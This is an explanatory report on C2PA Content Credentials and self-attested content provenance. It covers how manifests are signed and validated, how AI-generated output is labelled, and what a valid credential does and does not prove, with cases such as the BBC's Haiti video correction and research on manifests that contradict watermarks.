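# Content provenance schemes in which the tool vouches for its own output

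## What does it mean for a tool to vouch for its own output?

Content provenance is the record of what made a digital file, when, and what happened to it afterwards. Cameras, editing programs and AI image generators increasingly write this record themselves and attach it to the photographs, videos, recordings and documents they produce. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that calls its signed records Content Credentials.

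Self-attestation is a statement about a file by the device, program or AI service that produced it. The schemes in this report usually rely on this kind of statement. For example, the evidence that a camera took a picture comes from the camera, and the evidence that a generative model made an image comes from the image generator. Independent attestation would come from a party that neither made the tool nor gains from the claim. How far a self-attested statement can be trusted depends partly on cryptography and partly on who has a reason to cheat.

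### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Suppose a garage emails a customer a photograph of a worn brake pad and a quote for replacing it. The customer wants to be sure that the garage sent the photograph and that nobody altered it on the way.

The check starts with a hash, a short string of digits that a program calculates from every byte of the file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a quite different one. Finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible, so the hash can identify the exact file. C2PA's explainer for general readers likens a file and its record to two puzzle pieces that fit only each other.

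A hash identifies the file but not the sender. Anyone who swapped the photograph could calculate a new hash for the replacement. The garage therefore needs a digital signature, which requires a key pair, two long numbers that are generated together and mathematically linked. The garage keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Its software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The customer's software then calculates the hash again from the photograph that arrived and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits it. The test fails if someone changed the photograph or signed with a different key. This is secure only if the private key stays secret and nobody can work it out from the public one.

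The customer also has to know whose public key it is, since an impostor can generate a key pair in a second and send out the public key under the garage's name. To confirm who holds a key, a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, issues a certificate, which is a small document stating that a given public key belongs to a given holder, and signs it with its own key. The customer's software carries a list of authorities it accepts and looks for a chain of signatures leading from the garage's certificate to one of them. Web browsers check websites in the same way, and C2PA (2025) notes that PDF documents have used such certificates since 2000. C2PA uses the same method but keeps its own trust list of certificate issuers whose signatures a checking program should accept.

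### Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Digital photographs carried metadata long before anyone signed it. Cameras write the model, the exposure and often the time and place into fields that follow the Exif standard, and picture agencies add captions and credits under a standard from the International Press Telecommunications Council. Anyone can edit this ordinary metadata, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues explain in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

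Signed metadata is the same kind of information with a digital signature added. If someone edits the metadata or the picture, the signature no longer matches and the checking software reports a failure. The signature does not stop anyone from deleting the metadata, which leaves a file that looks as if it never had any.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. An encoder shifts pixels or sound samples by amounts too slight for most people to notice, and a decoder can read the pattern later, often even after someone has altered the file. The pattern may hold information about the content's origin or only a reference number for a record stored elsewhere. A program computes a fingerprint from the content without changing the file. The method is similar to hashing but tolerates minor edits. The program then searches a database of known works for a matching fingerprint. Different works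 can produce matching fingerprints, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches.

In Young and colleagues' comparison, signed provenance resists forgery but is lost if a platform removes it, while an imperceptible watermark survives the platform but can be forged. Designers therefore combine the two, using the watermark to find a lost record and the signature to check it. In *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata*, Simmons and Winograd (2024) propose a strict version of this for television news. Both work for Verance, a watermarking company, yet they treat the watermark as untrusted. It carries a web address and a position in the programme, and only the signed record at that address counts as evidence.

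### Three questions about a signed file

Suppose the brake-pad photograph arrives with a valid signature that also covers a note reading "taken in our workshop on Tuesday". The customer can ask whether the garage signed this file, whether the stated origin is correct, and whether what the picture shows is true. People often treat these three questions as one.

Cryptography answers the first question if nobody has stolen the key and the certificate authority did its job, but it can't answer the second. The garage could have copied the picture from a parts catalogue and signed the same note, and the signature would still pass, because the calculation checks the wording of the note, not what happened in the workshop. Even if a mechanic did take the picture there on Tuesday, the brake pad might belong to somebody else's car, and no record of where the photograph came from can rule that out.

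C2PA claims only the first for a successful check. It says the check establishes that the record is well-formed and free from tampering, that the record belongs to the file, and that the signer is associated with a known trust list. C2PA expressly does not judge whether the provenance data is true. It also concedes in its explainer that provenance alone cannot show whether the content itself is "true, accurate or factual". Young and colleagues leave that judgement to the viewer, whose trust in the content has to rest on trust in the signer.

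Some of the vocabulary undermines this caution. C2PA's specification defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering, so a picture with a false statement of origin can be authentic in this sense. The explainer describes a possible badge or icon to signal that a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact". Someone who has not read the definition will probably take that badge as a yes to all three questions.

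### The toolmaker as witness

The garage signed its own photograph and wanted to sell a repair. Under C2PA's current design, the signer would normally be the camera app on the mechanic's phone, and the garage would not appear in the record unless somebody added it.

The company behind such a tool controls nearly everything the statement depends on. A camera maker builds the device, gives it a signing key and decides in the firmware which statements the device will sign. An AI company runs the model that produces an image and signs a statement that a model produced it. The user presses a button or types a prompt and has little say in the statement's wording. C2PA uses the term "claim generator" for the hardware or software that writes and signs the record. According to its security guidance, the claim generator's identity is the basis for any decision to trust the record.

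Earlier versions of C2PA's specification gave people a larger role. In the April 2023 version, the signer could be human or non-human, and people who helped make a work could add their own credentials. Version 2.0, from January 2024, removed identified people from the core format, required the claim generator to be the signer, and introduced a default trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software. The specification's version history calls this a philosophical change. The core record is now a tool's account of its own work, though photographers and publishers can still add their names through optional extensions.

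There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Often only the tool is in a position to record how a file was made, and its maker rarely has a stake in any particular picture. C2PA also cites user privacy as a reason for leaving human identity out of the core format. But the toolmaker does have a stake in the tool's reputation. If a camera signs something it should not have signed, or a generator leaves off a label, the faulty product also produces the record that ought to reveal the fault.

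Some outside organizations check the tool without looking at the individual photograph. A certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to a certain product, and C2PA's Conformance Program, which began in 2025, requires toolmakers to sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their products follow the rules. A separate timestamp server can attest that an individual file's hash existed at a given moment. This gives a latest possible date for the file but doesn't show how it was made.

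### Opposite reasons to cheat

A signing camera attaches a signed record of capture to a photograph. An editor or an insurer may give more weight to a photograph with such a record, so someone passing off a fabricated picture has a reason to forge one, and the owner of a genuine photograph has a reason to keep the record. Signatures work well here because a forger has to obtain a trusted key, find a flaw in the checking, or get a genuine device to sign something false, and the defenders know what they have to protect. If the record is lost by accident, the photograph is no worse off than most photographs in circulation, which have no such record.

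With an AI generator, by contrast, anyone who wants to deceive people with a picture has a reason to remove the label identifying it as AI-generated, and removing it requires no key. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that signing does not protect against the complete removal of a record. Removal also does more harm here, because viewers who have learned to expect labels on AI images may mistake an unlabelled one for a photograph. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

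When a generator's label is present, though, it is probably easier to believe than a camera's. A toolmaker gains little by falsely claiming that its model made something, and most other people have no reason to forge such a label. Some do, however. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, in which someone makes a genuine recording appear synthetic, or a synthetic one appear genuine. A politician caught on video, for example, might want the footage labeled as AI-generated. Evidence about one use therefore transfers poorly to the other. We can't estimate how many AI labels survive an upload from the fact that nobody has ever extracted a particular camera's key.

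### From news footage to AI labels

The companies that began this work were thinking mainly about authorship and news. Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with The New York Times Company and Twitter on 4 November 2019. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) described it as a project to develop an industry standard for attribution that would let creators identify themselves and show how much they had modified their work.

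At Microsoft, England, Stokes and colleagues (2020) argued in *AMP* that software for detecting manipulated media might help in the short term but would fail as the fakes improved, and that people would have to rely on certified sources instead. In their system the publisher signed a manifest, a record that accompanies the media, so a news organisation vouched for its own material. The BBC, CBC Radio Canada, The New York Times and Microsoft set up Project Origin the same year, according to Microsoft's *What can we do?* (2021).

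C2PA combined the technical side of the two efforts. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which has technology for secure smartphone photography, founded it on 22 February 2021. In its announcement, C2PA (2021) gave disinformation, misinformation and online content fraud as the reasons. C2PA (2021) published a draft specification for comment on 1 September. Version 1.0 is dated December 2021, and C2PA (2022) released it to the public on 26 January 2022.

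The turn towards AI was gradual. In October 2022, version 1.2 of the specification added a field for the type of source to the record of each action, and tools now use this field to declare that a model generated the content. In March 2023, Adobe (2023) promised to tag the output of Firefly, its new family of generative models. OpenAI, Meta and Google all announced in the second week of February 2024 that they would embrace Content Credentials, as Horvitz (2024), Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recorded in *Together*. Governments have since begun to require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, and C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) is a guide for developers on how to do it.

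More cameras now sign their pictures, and Young and colleagues predict that most media will come to mix captured and generated material, with the generated part eventually the larger. They expect the priority then to return to certifying what is real, which was the original purpose of the Microsoft prototype.

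## How does a Content Credential work, from signing to checking?

A Content Credential consists of one or more manifests, which are signed entries that tools add to a file as they make or edit it. Each manifest holds assertions, which are single statements such as "a camera captured this", and a claim, which lists the assertions and names the tool. A signature covers the claim. Suppose the mechanic photographs the worn brake pad with a phone whose camera app signs its pictures. The garage's receptionist then brightens the picture in an editing program, and the customer opens the result in a validator, a program that checks the credential.

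C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, sets out what each of these programs must do. The current version, 2.5 (9 October 2026), builds the record from the same parts as version 2.3 (December 2025).

### What the camera app writes down

When the mechanic takes the photo, the camera app acts as the claim generator and first creates the assertions. In C2PA's example of a photograph, these include information about the camera, a thumbnail, and hashes that tie the manifest to the picture. C2PA's implementation guidance also requires an actions assertion, which records whether the tool created the content or opened an existing file. The camera app writes "created", and the receptionist's editor will later write "opened".

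Since version 2.0, the claim has contained two lists of assertions. The signer vouches for everything on the "created assertions" list. The "gathered assertions" list is for material that reached the app from elsewhere, including anything a person typed. If the mechanic adds the note "taken in our workshop on Tuesday", it belongs on the gathered list. The signature would reveal any later change to the wording, but the app's maker does not vouch for the note.

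The rule for location data is similar. The phone stores its coordinates in the ordinary Exif metadata, and the manifest's hash can cover that metadata so that any change can be detected. But C2PA holds the signer responsible for the coordinates only if the app also copies them into an assertion on the created list. A validator that displays everything together, without showing which list each item came from, would make the mechanic's note look as well supported as the phone's measurements.

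### Tying the record to the picture

The hard binding is the assertion that connects the manifest to the photograph. It is a cryptographic hash of the file's exact bytes, which lets a validator establish that the manifest belongs to this file and that nobody has changed the file since the app signed it. A standard manifest must have exactly one hard binding.

The app normally stores the manifest inside the photograph. The manifest has to contain a hash of the file, but adding the manifest changes the file and therefore the hash. C2PA solves this with an exclusion range, a stretch of the file that the hash leaves out. Suppose the finished file is 3,000,000 bytes long and the manifest occupies 40,000 of them, starting at byte 20. The app calculates the hash from bytes 0 to 19 and from byte 40,020 to the end.

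The app also has to know the length of the record before it has finished writing it, because in a JPEG file the record comes before the image data and pushes everything after it further along. It therefore works in two passes:

1. It writes a provisional manifest with blank spaces for the hash and the signature, and puts it into the file. C2PA recommends about 25 kilobytes of padding for the signature.
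2. With the layout fixed, it fills in the position and length of the exclusion range, calculates the hash, signs the claim, and trims the padding so that the total length stays the same.

Exclusion ranges also let people edit metadata after signing. A picture agency may need to add a caption to the traditional metadata after the photographer has signed the file, and if the hash covered the whole file, the caption would be flagged as tampering. Version 2.2 therefore allowed byte-range hashes to leave out these metadata sections. C2PA still recommends, where possible, covering metadata and using a single exclusion range, because changes in an excluded range don't affect the hash and so go undetected.

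For JPEG and several other common formats, C2PA recommends a variation that follows the structure of the file. A JPEG consists of named segments, which the tool lists in order and hashes individually or in groups. The validator rejects a file with a segment that isn't on the list. For long videos, the tool can hash the file in chunks and combine the results into a tree of hashes, so that a player can check each chunk before showing it.

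### The claim and the signature

Once the assertions are ready, the app hashes each one and writes the results into the claim, along with its own name and a unique identifier for the file. It then signs the claim with its private key. With H for the hash function, usually SHA-256, the calculation runs as follows:

- d = H(the file's bytes outside the exclusion range)
- aᵢ = H(assertion i), where one of the assertions contains d
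- claim = the tool's name, the file's identifier and the list a₁ to aₙ
- s = Sign(private key, claim)

The signature s therefore protects the photograph indirectly. The app signs a short list of hashes, one of which is the hash of an assertion that contains d, the hash of the pixels. Someone who changed the picture could calculate a new d and put it into the assertion, but the assertion's hash would then no longer match the one in the claim. Correcting the claim would invalidate the signature, and making a new signature requires a private key.

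The signature also covers the app's certificate and those of any intermediate issuers, so nobody can substitute a different signer's certificate without being detected. The validator only has to hold the root certificates, which belong to the issuers at the top of each chain.

### A date from a separate server

Certificates expire. If the camera app's certificate runs out in 2027 and the garage and its customer are still arguing about the brake pad in 2029, the validator needs evidence that the app signed the picture while the certificate was valid.

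The app can get this evidence from a timestamp server. It sends the server a hash calculated from the signature, and the server returns a signed statement that this hash existed at a certain time. The server never receives the photograph. The app stores the statement, called a trusted timestamp, next to the signature. A validator can then check whether the certificate was valid at that time instead of today. Without a timestamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.

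C2PA tells claim generators to obtain a timestamp "if possible", because a phone may have no connection. A tool can add the timestamp later in an update manifest, which adds information without changing the picture. The timestamp then shows when the phone or another tool reached the server, which may be hours or days after the mechanic took the photograph. The app can also record its own signing time, but that time comes from the device's clock, and a validator must not use it to decide whether a certificate was valid.

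Before signing, the app should also check with the certificate issuer whether it has revoked the certificate (cancelled it early, for instance because someone stole the key). The app attaches the issuer's signed response to the manifest. A validator can then check, even offline, what the certificate's status was at the time of signing.

The app has now stored the complete manifest in the photograph. Some formats, such as BMP images, can't hold a manifest, so the tool has to keep it in a separate file or online. A validator can look for the manifest under the same file name with the ending ".c2pa", or follow an address in the file's metadata or in the web server's response.

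### What happens when someone edits the picture

The receptionist brightens the photograph in an editing program that supports Content Credentials. This changes nearly every pixel, so the camera app's hash no longer matches. The program therefore keeps the old manifest as history and adds a new one for the edited file.

In the new manifest, the original photograph is an ingredient, C2PA's word for existing material that goes into a file. The editor first acts as a validator and checks the photograph against the camera app's manifest. It then writes an ingredient assertion containing the results of that check and hashes of the camera app's manifest and signature. It records that it opened the picture and adjusted the brightness, calculates a new hard binding from the edited file, and signs the new claim with its own key. The file now contains two manifests. The last is the active manifest,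 and its hard binding must match the current file.

The ingredient assertion also records how the material relates to the new work. The photograph is the parent of the brightened version. If the receptionist pasted in the garage's logo, the logo would be a component. A picture used to prompt a generative model would be an input.

The edited file rarely includes the original pixels. As C2PA explains, the validator then cannot test the camera app's hard binding again, because the bytes it refers to are gone. The validator can still confirm that the camera app's signature is intact and that the editor referred to this particular manifest. But the customer has to trust the editor's statement that the original photograph matched its manifest when the editor opened it. Each further edit adds another toolmaker the customer has to trust.

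The list of edits may also be incomplete. C2PA recommends, but does not require, that a tool state whether it has listed every action. If the receptionist had cropped the picture in a program without C2PA support and then opened it in the signing editor, the editor would have found a mismatch. According to C2PA's explainer, the editor's signer would then implicitly attest to the crop by signing the new version, even though the record didn't describe it.

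An editor can also remove an assertion from an earlier manifest, for example to hide the location of someone who filmed police violence. C2PA calls this redaction. The new claim must identify the missing assertion by its label, so a validator can detect that somebody removed a thumbnail or a set of metadata. Under the rules, an editor may not redact the list of actions or the hard binding.

### What the validator computes

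The customer opens the brightened photograph in a validator. Under the specification, the validator can run most checks in any order, but it must look for a usable timestamp before deciding whether to trust the certificate. The following table lists the main checks and the code the validator reports if each one fails.

| Check | What the validator does | Failure code |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Finds the last manifest in the file and reads its claim | `claim.missing` |
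| Signer | Follows the certificates to an issuer on its trust list | `signingCredential.untrusted` |
| Signature | Uses the signer's public key to test the signature against the claim | `claimSignature.mismatch` |
| Time | Compares the trusted timestamp, or today's date if there is none, with the certificate's dates | `claimSignature.outsideValidity` |
| Revocation | Reads the issuer's attached answer or asks the issuer online | `signingCredential.ocsp.revoked` |
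| Assertions | Hashes every assertion again and compares the results with the claim | `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` |
| Ingredients | Hashes the earlier manifest and compares the result with the ingredient assertion | `ingredient.manifest.mismatch` |
| File | Hashes the bytes outside the exclusion range and compares the result with the hard binding | `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` |

The validator can check the ingredient in one of two ways. If it accepts the editor's earlier results, it only needs to confirm that the camera app's manifest has the expected hash. Otherwise, it repeats the checks on the camera app's signature, certificate and assertions, except for the hard binding. It must use this longer method if an editor has redacted anything, because redaction changes the manifest's hash.

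C2PA defines three grades for the result of checking a manifest. A manifest is well-formed if its structure follows the rules, valid if it is well-formed and passes the cryptographic checks, and trusted if it is valid and the signer's certificate leads back to a trust list.

Some results are informational and do not cause a rejection. For example, the validator notes when a manifest excludes more than the record itself, or when an ingredient arrived without any provenance. It may also skip the online revocation check, because the query could show an observer which file someone is examining. Skipping it protects that person's privacy but leaves revocation unchecked if the manifest contains no answer from the issuer. The adequacy of such rules is disputed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures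 or legal evidence.

### One changed byte

If someone alters a single byte of the brake pad's image data after the receptionist has signed the file, the signature still passes because the claim has not changed. The assertions also still match their hashes in the claim. But the file's hash no longer matches the one in the hard binding, so the validator rejects the manifest with the code `assertion.dataHash.mismatch`, or `assertion.boxesHash.mismatch` if the editor hashed the JPEG by segments.

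A changed byte elsewhere produces a different result:

- In an assertion, such as the one describing the camera, it makes the assertion's hash disagree with the claim.
- In the claim, it makes the signature fail.
- In the timestamp, it makes the validator ignore the timestamp and use today's date, so the manifest can still pass if the certificate has not expired.
- In an exclusion range, it leaves the hash unchanged. The validator therefore has to check separately that the range around the manifest contains only the manifest and permitted padding.

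The file hash does not show how serious the change was. A forger who replaces the brake pad and a messaging app that compresses the picture both cause a mismatch. According to C2PA's specification, a validator cannot tell an altered file from a file with the wrong manifest attached. After a mismatch, software should withhold the manifest's information or show it with a warning that the signer is not responsible for it.

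### Finding a lost record

A hard binding is designed to fail when the file changes, so it can't be used to recognise a compressed copy of the same photograph. C2PA therefore also allows soft bindings, its term for a watermark or fingerprint that identifies the content itself. A manifest may have several soft bindings or none.

If the customer's messaging app deletes the manifest, a validator can use the soft binding to retrieve a copy from an online collection. C2PA calls a record with this kind of backup a durable Content Credential. Retrieval works only if somebody stored the manifest and the validator can find the collection that holds it.

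C2PA forbids tools from using a soft binding as a hard one. A watermark that survives compression may also survive an edit that changes what the picture shows. The recovered manifest gives the history of the version the editor signed, but its hard binding will not match the compressed copy. The customer learns which signed photograph the copy probably came from, but not whether anyone has altered the picture since it was signed.

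### The field that marks AI output

Had an image generator made the brake-pad picture, its manifest would have had the same structure. The difference would be in the actions assertion, where a field called `digitalSourceType` gives the kind of source. Most of its values come from a vocabulary that the International Press Telecommunications Council maintains. These are the main ones:

| Value | Meaning |
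|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A generative model produced the content |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | The content combines a model's output with other material, such as a photograph with a generated object in it |
| `algorithmicMedia` | A program produced the content without learning from examples, as with a fractal |
| `digitalCapture` | A camera or recorder captured the content from life |
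| `computationalCapture` | A camera merged several captured frames into one, as many phones do |
| `humanEdits` | A person altered the content with non-generative tools |

C2PA has added values of its own, including `trainedAlgorithmicData` for model output that is not media, such as a table of figures, and `empty` for a blank canvas.

The value applies to an action, so one file can contain several. If the receptionist used a generative tool to remove an oil stain from the photograph, the camera app's manifest would still contain `digitalCapture`, and the editing software's manifest would add `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`. A validator could then report a photograph if it checked only the original source, or an AI image if it checked for any sign of AI. Both reports would be consistent with the record, so a short label such as "made with AI" depends on how the validator's developer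 chose to summarise it.

Like the rest of the manifest, the value is self-attestation, and no step in the validation examines the picture for traces of AI.

### Who decides which signers count

The check on the signer depends least on mathematics. Whether the validator reports the signer as trusted depends on which list it uses.

C2PA publishes the default trust list, the C2PA Trust List. It contains the root certificates of issuers, not the names of individual cameras or programs. The camera app counts as a trusted signer if its certificate leads back to one of these roots and permits it to sign claims. Each entry can have a start and an end date, so C2PA can stop trusting an issuer from a certain day without discrediting everything its customers signed earlier.

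C2PA introduced a separate list for timestamp servers with version 2.1 in September 2024. Running a reliable clock is a different job from confirming that a key belongs to a certain camera app, and an issuer approved for one is not automatically approved for the other. Similarly, a certificate for timestamps is not acceptable for signing claims.

Validators that follow the specification must include C2PA's lists, but developers and users can add others. A newspaper, for example, could add the issuer that certifies its own photographers. A user can also keep a private address book of individual signers, which the developer must initially leave empty. As a result, one validator may show the signer of a photograph as trusted while another shows the same signer as unknown. C2PA advises that a signing tool warn its user if the tool's own validator would not accept the certificate, but the tool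 may sign anyway.

Most people will never change the settings, so C2PA and the developers of validators largely make the decision. The list separates issuing certificates from making tools, but the toolmakers' own association sets the conditions for both.

### The Conformance Program and its assurance levels

In its first years, C2PA had a specification but no formal way to establish that a product followed it, and validators relied on an interim list of certificates. The Conformance Program, which soft-launched on 4 June 2025 and fully launched that October, was meant to give the official list a more formal basis. C2PA approves certificate issuers, whose root certificates then go on the list. It also approves products, which can then obtain certificates from those issuers.

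C2PA froze the interim list at the end of 2025. Certificates already on it remain valid until they expire, some in 2027 or later, so pictures signed under the old and new arrangements will circulate together for some time. A validator that uses only the official list will treat the older signers as untrusted even if their signatures are mathematically sound.

The program also gives products an assurance level, a grade for how well they protect their signing. It began with two:

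- **Level 1** accepts protection in software. The maker has to show how the product safeguards its signing key and restricts access to it.
- **Level 2** requires secure hardware. The key has to stay in a protected component, and the device has to provide evidence from that hardware that the genuine, unmodified product is running before the issuer grants a certificate.

For the mechanic's phone, the difference between Level 1 and Level 2 matters most if an attacker takes control of the operating system. At Level 1, the attacker might be able to copy the key and sign pictures on another machine. Level 2 is designed to keep the key inside the phone and to withhold certificates from a device that cannot show it is intact.

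### What changed from version 2.0 to 2.5

The rules for the brake-pad photograph would have been looser a few years ago. Version 2.0 separated the signer's own assertions from gathered ones. Version 2.1 addressed all publicly disclosed security vulnerabilities, according to its version history. It also required validators to check ingredients and made the "created" or "opened" action compulsory. Version 2.2, from May 2025, introduced a certificate permission specifically for signing C2PA claims and limited the official trust list to certificates that have it. Before that, validators had looked for general permissions for email or document signing.

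Version 2.3 extended the standard to live video, according to C2PA's announcement. A broadcaster cannot sign the hash of a programme that has not finished, so its software signs the stream in segments. The validator also checks that the segments arrive in order. The software can use temporary session keys, but it must link each key to the broadcaster's certificate. Version 2.3 also covers plain text, where the tool hides the manifest in a run of invisible Unicode characters. If someone copies one paragraph of a signed article, the check fails, and the validator should report, if possible, that the text is a fragment.

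Version 2.3 also lets the receptionist's editor record which version of the specification and which trust list it used to check the camera app's manifest, so a later reader can find out more about that check. Manifests can now also link to outside material without including a hash of it. Because that material could change after signing, C2PA requires such links to go on the gathered list, whose contents the signer does not vouch for.

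The most important recent change is that version 2.5 added ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. All the methods that version 2.3 allows would be vulnerable to a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which could work out a private key from the public one. The explainer for version 2.4 still described ML-DSA as a future addition. Photographs signed before the change keep their older signatures unless somebody signs them again.

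## What does a valid credential prove, and what does it leave open?

Suppose nobody has stolen a key, the certificate issuer checked the applicant properly, and the validator reports the receptionist's brightened photograph of the brake pad as trusted, the highest of C2PA's three grades. The garage's customer can then conclude that someone or something with access to the editing program's private key signed this record, by the date on the trusted timestamp if there is one. The customer can also conclude that nobody has changed the assertions, or any part of the file outside an exclusion range, since the signing.

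The ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, writes of "ironclad mathematical certainty" about which key signed a photograph and whether its bits have changed since. The link between the key and the product is less certain because it rests on an issuer's checks, and none of these conclusions is about the brake pad.

Suppose a credential contains an assertion P, such as "a camera captured this picture". The validator establishes that the signer S attached P to this file. To conclude that P is true, the customer must also assume that S attaches P only to files of which it is true. Whether that holds depends on how the maker designed the product, whether its software has bugs, what people can feed into it and who else can use the key, none of which the validator tests. Even if the assumption sometimes fails, a valid credential is good evidence for P as long as S attaches P to true cases far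 more often than to false ones. A longer key or a better hash would not make that evidence any stronger.

### What a true assertion leaves open

P may be true but misleading. If the mechanic had pointed the phone at a computer screen showing somebody else's brake pad, an ordinary camera app would still have recorded `digitalCapture`. That record would arguably be correct, since the phone did photograph a real screen. A staged scene also produces an accurate record of capture. A forged camera signature is a different problem, because the statement of capture is itself false.

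False captions probably matter more in practice. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), genuine images paired with false claims are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. A picture makes a false claim more credible, and a written rebuttal only partly reverses this effect. A credential can't prevent false captions, because the caption is usually in the post and the hash covers only the file. It can help in one common case. If someone passes off an old photograph of a flood as yesterday's, a signed date would contradict the caption, provided the record survived and the viewer looked at it.

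A genuine recording can also mislead because of where it starts and stops. Hypha's *Who took this photo?* gives the example of a politician who presents an opponent's argument to refute it. A verified account then shares a fully signed 15-second clip out of context.

A manifest's list of edits also doesn't show how much the edits changed a picture's meaning, because a small edit can change it more than a large one. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) compares two photographs. Someone retouched John Filo's Pulitzer-winning picture of the 1970 Kent State shootings for aesthetic reasons, and several magazines printed the result. A 2018 photograph of the French football team at the presidential palace seemed to show the Black players in the second row, which led to accusations of racial discrimination. Someone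 had cropped it, and the original had Black players in the front row. A manifest could have listed both edits accurately, but the crop would have looked more innocent than the retouching.

### The BBC's video from Haiti

The BBC, a C2PA founder, ran into this gap in March 2024, within weeks of introducing credentials on its news site. Its fact-checking team, BBC Verify, had examined a video of a gunfight in a cemetery in Haiti. The new feature showed readers how journalists had checked such material. BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* describes the aim as building the team's detailed checks into the published media, so a record of them would stay with the file if people shared it elsewhere.

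On 28 March the BBC added a correction to its launch announcement, *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*. Some of the gunfire on the soundtrack came from an older, unrelated video, and a social media user had misleadingly edited it in. The BBC muted that part and updated its commentary.

The correction concerns the BBC's judgement of the footage and mentions no fault in the signature. The BBC was assessing somebody else's recording, unlike a toolmaker describing its own output, and it had a reputation to lose as a news organisation, but it still missed the edit. The credential let readers see who had checked the video and how, which gave critics something specific to challenge, and someone did alert the BBC to the altered sound.

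Attaching the assessment to the file also made it harder to retract. The BBC could change its own page, but anyone who had saved the earlier file would still have the earlier assessment inside it. A validator should keep accepting that copy, because revocation cancels a signer's certificate, not a single mistaken statement.

Journalists assessed the Haiti video, and the credential recorded their conclusion. At the launch, PetaPixel's *BBC Embraces Content Credentials to Verify Images* (2024) incorrectly reported that the BBC had verified the video "using the Content Credentials tool".

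### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A record can also mislead by omission. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) studied images whose manifests describe only human editing while a watermark in the pixels identifies them as AI-generated. Both checks pass because the validator doesn't check for the watermark and the watermark detector doesn't read the manifest.

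The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and prepared seven versions of each, 3,500 in all. One version had neither a watermark nor a manifest. The other six carried Pixel Seal, Meta's invisible 256-bit watermark. One of the six had no manifest, one had a manifest declaring that a model created the image, and four had the misleading manifest. The researchers also applied compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot to three of those four to test whether the contradiction would survive ordinary handling.

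The detector counted a watermark as present if it recovered more than 75% of the 256 bits correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, and the unmarked images averaged 50.2%. The watermarked images averaged 99.9% before any further processing, and the worst result after cropping or the simulated screenshot was above 90%. All 2,000 images with the misleading manifest therefore passed both checks, with contradictory results.

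Nemecek and colleagues also submitted one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public website for checking credentials. The site reported the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, and as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. In both cases, the only warning was that the site did not recognise the certificate issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. In C2PA's terms, the manifests were valid but not trusted. The researchers expect that a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning but not the contradiction. This is plausible given what validators check, but they did not test it.

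They also attribute the result to the C2PA standard, which they say permits a signer to leave out the AI origin. This is a little too simple, because a stricter validator could have flagged the misleading manifest. The manifest records an edit but not that the program first created or opened the file, and C2PA has required one of those two actions since version 2.1. Even then, the manifest would not have shown that a model made the picture.

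As a remedy, the researchers propose a joint audit, in which one program reads both the manifest and the watermark and flags any image where the watermark indicates AI but the manifest does not. They also suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to check for an existing watermark before they sign. The audit classified all 3,500 images correctly, but the test was easy because the researchers had inserted the watermark themselves and knew which one to look for. A public validator would need decoders for many companies' watermarks. The researchers acknowledge that a weaker watermark might not survive, which would leave the misleading manifest as the only evidence.

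The test set also contained no camera photographs or partly real pictures. This matters because the audit counts only the value `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` as a disclosure of AI. Taken literally, that rule would flag a photograph as a contradiction even if its AI retouching was honestly declared with the separate C2PA value for such edits.

### Reversal

Young and colleagues describe reversal attacks, in which partly real pictures are central. In one scenario, a genuine photograph contains a trivial AI edit, and its signed record correctly notes that an AI tool changed part of it. A viewer who sees only a short label saying the picture is AI-generated or modified may conclude that the event never happened. Stronger signatures would not help, because every assertion in the record is true.

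In the opposite scenario, a synthetic picture carries a false record of camera capture, so the viewer concludes that it is a photograph of a real event. The defence is to stop trusting the signer, but this works only if someone has noticed and reported the problem and the validator's trust list is up to date. The report also considers false dates. If a validator displays ordinary unsigned metadata, an altered date could make viewers think that a past disaster is happening now, or that a current event is old.

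Young and colleagues recommend that validators show which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. They also recommend showing the public only high-confidence results. To define these, they examined 60 combinations of results from the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 justified high confidence, and in all of them either the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. Under this policy, the public would see no provenance results for a compressed copy of a signed photograph, even if its watermark led back to the original.

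High confidence here means that the file and the signer's assertions are unchanged. The report goes further only for media that Microsoft both generated and signed in its own online service, where Microsoft can also affirm that the assertions are accurate. This supplies the missing premise that S attaches P only when P is true, but the evidence for that premise is the toolmaker's knowledge of its own system.

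A genuine picture can get a misleading AI label even when no attacker is involved. For *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed a creator of finance content who had used a generative tool to make magazine images fit a layout. The creator considered these edits minor and had not disclosed them, partly for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past.

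### How viewers read the labels

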